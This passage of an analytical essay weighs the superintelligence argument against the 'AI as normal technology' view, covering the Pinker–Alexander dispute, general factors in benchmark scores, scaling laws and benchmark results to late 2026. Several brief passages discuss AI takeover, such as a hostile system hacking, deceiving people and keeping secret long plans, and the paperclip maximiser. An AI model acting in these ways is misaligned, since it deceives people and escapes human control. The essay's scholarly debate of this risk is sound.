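Narayanan and Kapoor call their position and the superintelligence position rival worldviews, in which assumptions, vocabulary and readings of the evidence support one another. Vox also described the two camps this way in 2025. The difference in worldviews explains some of the frustration on both sides. When the *AI 2027* team asks what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such scenarios make sense only within the other worldview. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't affect whether the essay is right. A more serious worry is that people can fit almost any evidence into a worldview, so it matters what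 Narayanan and Kapoor would accept as a refutation of theirs.

Proponents of the normal-technology view say most clearly what would count against it in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (*Asterisk*, November 2025), a joint statement with three members of the *AI 2027* team. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, including learning and adapting to new situations, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the normal view will have failed or lost its usefulness if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. *AI as Normal Technology* and its guide add smaller warning signs: successful self-improvement, rapid adoption in high-stakes work, and AI that clearly beats trained teams at forecasting.

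Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team both thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, yet might still be unable to reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website by the end of 2029. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that governments should watch for any rapid, secret improvement in AI. They also expected early 2029 to look much like 2025, though the *AI 2027* team only barely agreed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

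Some readers doubt that "normal" is the right word. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes Narayanan to expect gradual progress over a few decades to something very like AGI, which could replace people in much of what they do. The post asks what would be left for human brains once machines had overtaken them as engines overtook muscle. Narayanan and Kapoor do say that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, though they expect people to keep the work of controlling it and deciding its uses. They also say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that each claim in the superintelligence view combines a direction with a speed and a scale. Narayanan and Kapoor accept more of the direction than their title suggests, but they reject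 the speed and deny that people would lose control along the way.

Their test could settle the question too late, which matters to anyone who finds the superintelligence argument even moderately plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, so no laboratory result could establish it, and they have argued that people might not recognise AGI even after building it. Decisive evidence against the normal view would therefore arrive only once such systems were in use. Society could still adjust at that point if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about control, but not if MIRI is right.

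## Whether intelligence is one quantity that can keep growing

Defenders of the superintelligence argument say a machine could become far more intelligent than any human. The comparison suggests a single scale, with mice near the bottom, people some way up and plenty of room above them. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this scale by talking about power instead. Steven Pinker denies that the scale exists, and he and Scott Alexander argued about it in public in autumn 2026.

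### Pinker's objection

The dispute began on September 20, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he thinks debates with an audience vote reward put-downs and do little to find the truth. He offered four written arguments instead, the first about the concept of intelligence. In his view, people who predict doom treat intelligence as an amount of power and extrapolate it from animals to dull humans, to smart humans, to AI and finally to a superintelligence that knows everything. Pinker answers that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some kinds of problem well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

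The letter also argues that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, according to the Chinese news site IT之家. It criticises, for example, the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that uses human bodies as raw material because its only goal is to make paperclips. Pinker had made a related complaint in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he wrote that such stories require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. But he does take bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unchecked AI agents seriously, and he wants careful safety engineering, independent oversight and human control to deal with them.

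Steven Pinker questioned the concept of superintelligence in a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, recorded in New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022). Aaronson asked him to imagine Einstein's mind running at many times its normal speed. Pinker replied that "superintelligence" was like "superpower". Anyone can list what Superman does and would recognise him on sight, he said, but it doesn't follow that some advanced physiology produces all those abilities together, or that larger doses of steroids would lead to it. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes with approval a passage in which he says that talk of an AI threat has lost touch with cognitive psychology, evolutionary biology and real AI.

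The analogy is a fair reminder that having a word for something doesn't mean anyone has discovered it. But it fits AI less well than it did in 2022, because developers have a procedure that has made successive models better at many things at once.

### Alexander's appeal to the record

Soon after the letter appeared, Alexander replied that his argument does not depend on anything philosophically dubious. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will become more intelligent than humans.

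Alexander then goes through Pinker's earlier forecasts. By his account, Pinker began doubting in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2022 they argued about GPT-3's failures at simple problems, such as adding one trophy to two trophies on a table. Alexander expected larger models to overcome these failures, and Pinker guessed that they would not. Aaronson recalled in *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling* that Pinker and his allies were more struck by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more struck by its abilities. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models at the time could not work out that somebody alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

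GPT-4 could add the trophies, and Pinker now admits he underestimated how capable language models would become. His record is a good reason to discount his predictions about what such models will fail at next, but a weaker reason to reject his concept of intelligence. Someone could think intelligence is a collection of separate mechanisms and still expect engineers to improve every one of them.

### The general factor in test scores

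Alexander's second reply concerns the concept of intelligence itself. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They summarise this pattern as a general factor, g, which is the basis of IQ tests. Alexander cites studies that found similar factors in rats, primates and birds, and across animal species. He suggests that the factor separating chimpanzees from mice may be little more than the number of neurons. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Hanania suggested to Pinker that long arguments over g, including against some ridiculous objections, may have primed its supporters to see one linear scale running across species and on to machines.

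The animal evidence partly supports Alexander. A factor among individual rats shows that some rats are better all-round learners than others, but it does not show that species can be ranked the same way. Rankings of species also have exceptions. Clark's nutcracker, a bird with a brain far smaller than a chimpanzee's, hides thousands of seeds each autumn and finds many of them months later. Most people consider chimpanzees more intelligent than nutcrackers, but that would not help anyone predict which animal is better at finding buried seeds.

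For AI, Alexander relies on a 2024 paper by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, and applied a technique called principal-component analysis. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. After subtracting each test's average, the analyst looks for weights w₁, w₂, …, wₖ, whose squares add up to 1, that make the combined score

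z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

vary as much as possible from model to model. Here x₁ is a model's score on the first test, and so on. This combined score is the first principal component. The second captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on until nothing remains. If λ₁, λ₂, …, λₖ are the variances of the components, the first one's share of the total is λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ). Ruan and his co-authors found a share of about 80% for the first component, and about 97% for the first three together.

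If eight tests had equal variance and every pair had the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance would be (1 + 7r)/8, so a share of 80% would mean a correlation of about 0.77 between any two tests. A model that does well on one of these tests therefore usually does well on the rest, and a single number predicts much of its performance. Alexander says that the factor explains about 80% of the variance on any benchmark, which is slightly wrong. The 80% applies to all the tests together, and the share for an individual test can be higher or lower.

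The analysis does not show why the scores rise together. Developers who spend more on computing power and data tend to get better results on every test, and that could produce the factor even if the skills work in different ways. A common cause may not be necessary, either. Shalizi's *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) makes this point about human IQ, building on work by the psychologist Godfrey Thomson. If each test draws on a large, overlapping selection of many independent abilities, the scores will correlate and a general factor will appear.

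The share also depends on which models go into the table. A comparison that includes both very weak and very strong models will usually produce a large first component, because the overall gap between them is much larger than their other differences. Among the few best models, their different strengths would account for more of the variation. A factor calculated from models alone also does not show where a human would fall on the same scale. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that AI does not think or reason as humans do and wants better methods of measuring what it does. A lawyer who passes the bar exam can probably also keep track of a client's instructions for a month. The same inference may fail for a language model, because it is based on experience with people.

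### From a factor to a forecast

A general factor does not by itself justify extrapolation beyond the range in which researchers observed it. Between the ages of two and twelve, children's height, vocabulary, running speed and arithmetic all rise together, and a single factor would explain most of the differences between children. Extending that factor to age forty would greatly overestimate height and running speed, because the growth process that produced the correlations affects each trait differently later on. Height levels off, running speed declines and vocabulary may keep growing.

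Ruan and his co-authors provide some of the additional evidence that an extrapolation needs. They fitted curves to weaker models and used them to predict the results of stronger ones, including GPT-4's performance as an agent. The predictions matched the results well, which supports extrapolating a modest distance on familiar kinds of test. Alexander wants to extrapolate further, on the grounds that the process that produced past gains is still running. He accepts that progress will level off somewhere, but sees no compelling argument that this will happen just below the human level. Sceptics have not supplied one, but the absence of a known ceiling is weaker support than a measured trend that extends past human ability.

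Even a successful forecast would leave it unclear what units intelligence is measured in. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects to Sam Altman's claim that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". The claim makes sense only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence. The essay also criticises Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for likening GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student and then extrapolating. Children pass through those grades in order, but the grades need not measure distance along one dimension.

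The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which one scratches which, so its numbers show the order of hardness but not the size of the differences. It gives corundum 9 and diamond 10, although diamond is several times harder by direct measurement. If intelligence can likewise only be ranked, any numbers that preserve the order are equally valid, and whether it grows linearly or exponentially depends on which numbers are chosen. This also makes Pinker's 2023 remark about exponential improvement hard to assess, since he gave no unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Alexander cites as a sort of IQ for AI, does provide a numerical scale. But it assigns each model one number by design, so it cannot be independent evidence that intelligence is one quantity.

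It is possible to define intelligence as a single number. The same essay mentions that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter once collected about 70 definitions of intelligence, no two of which quite agreed. Legg and Hutter went on to propose a formula of their own in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

Here π is an agent, μ is an environment it might face, and V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, and environments with shorter programs count for more. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, so an agent's intelligence is its weighted average success across all of them. The formula shows that a single scale is coherent, but nobody can calculate the score exactly, and the weights change with the programming language used to measure K. Two agents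 could also have the same score and be good at completely different things, so the definition doesn't refute Pinker's point about mechanisms.

### Knowledge and control

Alexander's appeal to past progress does not answer Pinker's other claim, that a mind can learn about the world only by observing it. Statistics makes this claim precise. If researchers estimate a drug's average effect from n independent patients, and patients' responses have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the estimate is σ/√n. Halving the error takes four times as many patients, however intelligent the researchers are. More intelligent researchers could still find a less noisy measurement, design a better trial or notice that old data already contain the answer. These improvements can greatly reduce the number of new patients needed, but none of them lets a mind deduce a fact for which it has no evidence.

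The need to run experiments rules out omniscience, but the superintelligence argument only compares machines with the best humans, who have to run experiments too. A system that needed half as many trials as a human team would still have an advantage. The limit matters more for scenarios in which an AI invents decisive new technology within days, because the first device built on an untested theory usually fails.

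A sceptic can also grant that a machine could reach any level of intelligence but deny that it would get its way. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, made this argument in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He asked his audience to imagine Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking was vastly more intelligent than the cat, but his intelligence would not help him if the cat didn't want to go in. Cegłowski's other example was the Emu War of 1932, when Australian soldiers with machine guns went after emus that were damaging crops, but gave up after the birds scattered into the countryside.

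Cegłowski's examples show that greater intelligence does not automatically bring control in a particular encounter, but they suggest the opposite about whole species. Hunters and settlers had already wiped out the emus of Tasmania, King Island and Kangaroo Island in the nineteenth century. After the army failed, the government turned to bounties, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 in six months of 1934. Cats live where people allow them to, and often cannot breed because people have had them neutered. Humans gained this control through tools, numbers and organisation built up over a long time, so the examples leave open whether an AI could acquire the equivalent. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire on the exchange, presents the same issue as the core of the disagreement. Pinker considers it a safeguard that AI depends on chips and electricity that humans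 supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over that control.

### General and instrumental intelligence

In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?* (*Ratio*, 2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that humans would lose control of a superintelligence requires general intelligence, the whole range of abilities that lets people outdo other animals. That range includes the ability to ask whether a task is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end.

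Müller and Cannon conclude that the argument fails whichever sense of "intelligence" its defenders choose. If the word changes meaning between premises, the conclusion does not follow. If it means general intelligence throughout, a machine that can examine its goals might reject a foolish one, so the orthogonality thesis is doubtful. If it means instrumental intelligence throughout, the thesis holds, but they see no reason to expect such a machine to escape human control. A Go program, for example, has no way to evaluate whether anything matters more than Go. They still think instrumental AI could do great damage through bad design or misuse.

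The usual rationalist reply, familiar on LessWrong, is that an agent can examine a goal without giving it up. It must judge its goals by some standard, and the standard it has is what it already wants. In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not now want the killings that would follow. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser could understand every objection to making paperclips and still keep its goal, because abandoning it would mean fewer paperclips.

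The reply also challenges the choice Müller and Cannon offer between instrumental and general intelligence. Legg and Hutter's formula describes an agent that is both. It is purely instrumental because it takes rewards as given, and general because it must succeed across an enormous range of environments. Such an agent would need to understand people, question its assumptions and drop intermediate aims that no longer served its purpose. The Go program stays within its game because it is narrow, and breadth does not seem to require moral insight. So the argument can remain valid with a single sense of "intelligence" throughout.

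Müller and Cannon's objection is stronger if moral reasons can motivate any agent that understands them, as some philosophers believe. It also highlights the Gandhi example's assumption that the agent has a settled goal to defend. Humans often have vague and conflicting goals, and they do change them after thinking. It is an empirical question whether an AI trained largely on human writing would behave more like Gandhi when offered the pill or more like an ordinary person, and a thesis about which minds are possible cannot answer it.

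### Better at the tasks that matter

The superintelligence argument needs an answer to the question in the subtitle of Robbins's satire, "Smarter at what?", but it does not need a single scale of intelligence. Alexander makes this point with *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues. The parody argues that no machine could be larger than a human, because size is not one quantity. Some people are tall and thin, others are short and fat, and a snake can be very long but only a few inches high. A cruise ship is still bigger than a person, so words such as "bigger" can be usable in extreme cases even though they are vague in close ones.

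The joke works because the ship exceeds a person in height, length, weight and volume. Likewise, if an AI did at least as well as a person on every task in some list, and better on at least one, it would score higher overall whatever positive weights anyone gave the tasks. If the AI is ahead on some tasks and behind on others, the ranking depends on the weights. Alexander agrees that today's systems are uneven in this way, which people in the field call "spikiness". He expects continued improvement to carry even their weakest abilities past the human level. That follows only if each of those abilities keeps improving for long enough. The general factor makes this more likely, but one skill could still stall, perhaps because developers have no easy way to score it in training.

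The relevant list is also shorter than "every cognitive task", because a hostile system would only have to be good at the tasks a takeover requires, such as hacking, deceiving people and carrying out long plans in secret. It could succeed despite being worse than humans at comforting a toddler, but it might fail if it couldn't keep a power station running, unless it could pay or deceive people into doing that work. The superintelligence argument therefore depends on AI surpassing people, equipped with their tools and institutions, on enough of these tasks at once. Pinker's objection doesn't rule this out, but it does mean that ability at one task is only partial evidence of ability at another. A record score in mathematics, for example, leaves it uncertain whether the same system could keep a secret plan going for a year.

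## Whether scaling current systems leads beyond human ability

Alexander's forecast that language models will pass the human level assumes that whatever produced the past gains will continue to produce them. For most of the past decade, those gains came from scaling, which means training larger neural networks on more data with more computing power. Researchers can describe one effect of scaling with a fairly accurate formula. Critics reply that the formula predicts smaller and smaller gains for each additional dollar, and that it doesn't measure ability. A few also claim to have proved mathematically that learning from data cannot produce a human-like mind.

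### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as parameters, data and computing power grow. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential set of them in 2020. The version most people now cite comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 models in 2022 and then a larger one called Chinchilla:

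L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and L is the loss at the end of training. The loss is the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, but several words could follow most phrases, so some loss is unavoidable. E is this unavoidable loss, A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents α and β determine how fast the last two terms shrink as N and D grow.

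To halve both terms, a developer has to multiply the number of parameters, N, by 2^(1/α) and the amount of data, D, by 2^(1/β). Hoffmann's paper gave 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, so the developer needs about 8 times the parameters and 12 times the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so it rises about 90-fold.

That figure is too high by nearly a factor of two. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the coloured dots in one of Hoffmann's charts and fitted the formula again. The new exponents were 0.3478 and 0.3658, so halving both terms takes about 49 times the computing power. Hoffmann's team had rounded its numbers too coarsely, and its fitting program had stopped before reaching the best values. One clue was the team's reported margin of error, which was so small that it would have required about 600,000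 training runs. The corrected formula recommends roughly 20 tokens of data per parameter, the ratio DeepMind actually used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also concluded that the original paper's practical advice is still sound.

For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739.

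Using 49 times as much computing power lowers this by 4%, to 1.8955. The typical probability the model gives to the right token (the geometric mean) rises from 13.9% to 15.0%. Another halving would require 49 times more computing power again, or nearly 2,400 times the original amount, and would bring half as much improvement.

The formula may also be slightly the wrong shape. It assumes that a larger model helps by the same amount however much data there is, or in mathematical terms that ∂²L/∂N∂D = 0. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, estimated this quantity from several hundred training runs and found that it was not zero. Extra parameters and extra data help more together than separately. The researchers, who work at Meta, propose

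L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E,

which is the Chinchilla formula when k = 1. They tested both formulas on runs larger than any used in the fitting. On Meta's own data, the average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%, but on another group's data it hardly changed, from 2.5% to 2.3%. An error of 5% is larger than the whole improvement that 49 times the computing power bought in the Chinchilla example. The largest model in these tests had 25 billion parameters, so a forecast for a much larger system could easily be off by as much as the developer hopes to gain. Still, the loss goes on falling with size and data under both formulas, and neither contains a wall.

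### Diminishing returns, and error that is not ability

Critics are right that the returns to scaling diminish. This is central to El Louadi's case against the superintelligence argument in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025). He points out that annual spending on AI research grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains had to shrink as models approached that limit, however fast the models were improving.

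El Louadi also presents a smooth curve of falling loss from 2012 to 2025 as evidence that no sudden acceleration has occurred. But he calculated the losses from the growth in computing power using Kaplan's scaling law, rather than measuring them, so the curve would have been smooth whatever had happened. His claim that developers achieved the progress with ever larger inputs is better supported. A company that quadruples its computing power every year halves the reducible terms about every 2.8 years, and it has to keep funding that growth.

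The other criticism is that predicting text well doesn't mean being able to do things. Most tokens in a document are easy to guess, and the few that depend on a difficult inference barely affect the average loss. This is a good reason not to infer ability from the loss, but it doesn't favour the sceptics in particular. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right with probability q, so it completes the task with probability q^100. Cutting the error per step from 2% to 1% raises the success rate from 13% to 37%, and cutting it again to 0.5% raises it to 61%. A small, expensive reduction in error can therefore make a useless system useful, though it may not if the remaining errors fall on the steps that matter.

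### What developers scale now

Larger models would also eventually need more text than people have written. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Under the corrected formula, halving the data term would take 100 trillion tokens, and halving it again would take over 660 trillion. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens. Developers can repeat data or generate more with other models, but both are harder than collecting more existing text.

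Since 2024 developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning, which lets a model learn from its own successes on problems that can be checked automatically, instead of only from solutions people have written down. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, learned in this way to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering and to abandon approaches that failed. OpenAI reported that o1 did better on a mathematics contest both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. The company plotted accuracy against the logarithm of computing power in both cases, and returns diminished here as well, since each equal gain required multiplying the computing power again.

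Extra computing power at run time helps most when a program can check whether an answer is right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, and the checker can pick it out. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time would then solve it 92% of the time in 50 attempts. Without a checker, it would have no sure way to choose among the 50 answers. This is probably one reason AI has improved faster at mathematics and programming than at, say, business strategy.

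"Scaling" used to mean larger models and more text. Now it often includes practice and thinking time, and some of the dispute about whether scaling works comes from this change. A critic who said in 2022 that larger models trained on more text would not be enough can reasonably claim that developers had to add something. But the superintelligence argument requires only that AI keeps progressing, by any method, so a method that engineers added to the same neural networks within a few years supports the argument more than it weakens it.

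### What the sceptics predicted

Yann LeCun has been the most prominent sceptic of scaling. On the Lex Fridman podcast in January 2022, he argued that a system trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly.

LeCun also argued that if a model has a probability e of going wrong at each token, the probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is (1 − e)^n, which falls towards zero as the answer gets longer. With e = 0.001, only 37% of 1,000-token answers would be correct, and practically no 10,000-token answers would be. The formula is the same as in the 100-step example, and it holds if errors are independent and nothing can undo them. But reasoning models correct some of their mistakes, so a longer answer is often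 more reliable. Despite these setbacks, LeCun still calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, Alliancy, September 2026). He has left Meta and founded a company to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves instead of predicting words.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, before ChatGPT and GPT-4. He thinks neural networks handle unfamiliar situations badly and need help from older methods that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. The title was plainly wrong about what was about to happen to AI's abilities. That year Marcus also offered Elon Musk a more specific bet on five tasks, including cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, answering questions about a novel, and turning any written mathematical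 proof into a form a computer can check. Musk's side would win if AI managed three of them by 2029. By late 2026 AI systems had come much closer to doing the proof task than the cooking task. *AGI has arrived* (Expansión, September 2026) reported that Marcus disputes that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, is AGI.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped to create the method, doubts that scaling current systems will lead to superintelligence, but he still expects superintelligence to arrive. He co-founded OpenAI and now runs a company called Safe Superintelligence. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he said that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, though with much bigger computers. He said that models generalise far worse than people do. For example, a coding model may fix one bug, introduce another, and then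 bring the first one back when a user complains. But he expected a system that learns as well as a human, and then surpasses humans, within 5 to 20 years. People who quote him against scaling sometimes leave out this forecast.

The most quoted sign of wider doubt is a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025. Of its 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would lead to AGI. The phrase is ambiguous, since some respondents may have counted reinforcement learning and long reasoning as current approaches, while others may have had only larger language models in mind. They also answered before nearly all the results that now matter most. Still, the survey shows that scepticism about scaling was a common professional opinion in early 2025.

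### The record up to late 2026

The ARC puzzles make a fair test because their designer, François Chollet, shared much of the sceptics' view. He wanted to measure how well a system learns a new rule rather than how much it has memorised. Each puzzle in the first two editions shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. When the second edition, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025, ordinary language models scored about zero and reasoning models a few percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77% in February 2026.

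The third edition replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April), the best of the leading models scored 0.50% when the test was released. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view. The lower score is the right one to compare with other models' scores. The gap suggests that Astra had trouble keeping track of a long game without those tools, although they were ordinary software.

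FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025 and that Astra scored 97.6%. Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared it saturated. The two scores are for different sets of problems, because Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. OpenAI also paid for much of the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems. Neither the change in the problem set nor OpenAI's involvement comes close to explaining a rise from 5% to nearly 100% in 14 months.

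Scores on a single test can approach the maximum quickly for reasons specific to that test, so it helps to combine many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts results from dozens of benchmarks on one scale. In Epoch's tables, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for Astra in September 2026. The increase was a little over 9 points a year in the first interval and about 16 in the last. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, shortly before reasoning models appeared. However points on the index relate to intelligence, these figures count against the claim that progress on tests had stalled by 2025.

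The mathematical claims of 2026 would be stronger evidence than any benchmark result if they hold up. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, the same one behind its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Many of the papers come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A successful check practically rules out a false step, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and that the result is worth having. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

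In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he had worked with Claude and believed he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture whose proof would settle much about how the prime numbers are distributed. Common Dreams reported the claim as unverified. Professional mathematicians have announced proofs of this conjecture before and been wrong, so this claim deserves little weight until specialists have checked it. Even if the proof is correct, that would not show how much of it was Claude's work.

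By late 2026, the specific predictions that scaling would soon stall had failed, including LeCun's and Marcus's. Pinker's guesses about what larger models would keep getting wrong had also failed. Sutskever's complaint has held up better. Language-learning researchers estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, and Llama 3's training data held roughly 100,000 times as many. This inefficiency matters less for a machine than for a person, because a developer can train a system once and copy it. It matters more where data are scarce, as with a new disease, or where a system has to learn a particular organisation's habits in a week.

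It is also unclear how far the gains extend beyond work that a program can score. The training methods of the past two years work best on problems with definite answers, such as puzzles and proofs, so a sceptic can reasonably doubt that they will produce a good diplomat. This is only limited reassurance about a takeover, because some of the relevant skills are easy to score. For example, a program can immediately check whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked.

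### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim something much stronger than a slowdown. They say they have proved that building human-like AI by learning from data is computationally intractable. In computer science this means that the time required grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n. A method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them when n is 100, but one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. If the proof did what they say, no practical amount of scaling would be enough.

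Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many flawless examples as she likes from a distribution 𝒟 of situations and the ways people behave in them, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A of at most a given length K. For a situation s, let B_s be the set of behaviours a human might show, and let B be the set of all possible behaviours. Her program must satisfy

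Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where n is the length of the description of a situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. If 5 behaviours out of 100 would be human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia has to do only slightly better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. She is even allowed to fail on most attempts. van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

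They then use a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable under the field's usual assumptions. It concerns strings of n bits, each labeled 0 or 1. One of two things is guaranteed to be true: either a short, efficient program predicts every label perfectly, or no short program predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which. No efficient method can do this in general, even though the two cases are so different.

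The argument proceeds by contradiction:

1. Suppose an efficient method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give M the labelled strings, treating each string as a "situation" and its label as the "behaviour".
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh strings, repeat the whole procedure many times, and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, M will sooner or later produce one that clearly beats guessing. If no short program can beat guessing, M's programs can't either.
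5. The test results therefore reveal which case is true, so M would solve Hirahara's problem efficiently. Since that is impossible, M cannot exist.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in an enormous number of situations, however impressive it looks. They think that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it hard enough.

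Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the mistake in step 2. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to Hirahara's strings, which have nothing to do with human behaviour, and assumes that it will work on them too. 𝒟 means the distribution of human behaviour in the problem statement but almost any distribution in the proof. The result is a proof that no efficient method can learn every pattern that an efficient program could produce, and computer scientists have known something close to that since the 1980s.

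Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it worked, would also rule out things machines already do. The mathematics is not specific to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images, and prove that no machine can learn to label them. Machines have done this well since 2012. One could even prove that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones. He compares the error to calling a particular puzzle unsolvable because puzzles of its type are hard in the worst case. Many puzzles of a hard type are easy because they have special structure, and human behaviour is highly structured. For example, a record of human chess moves contains almost no illegal ones.

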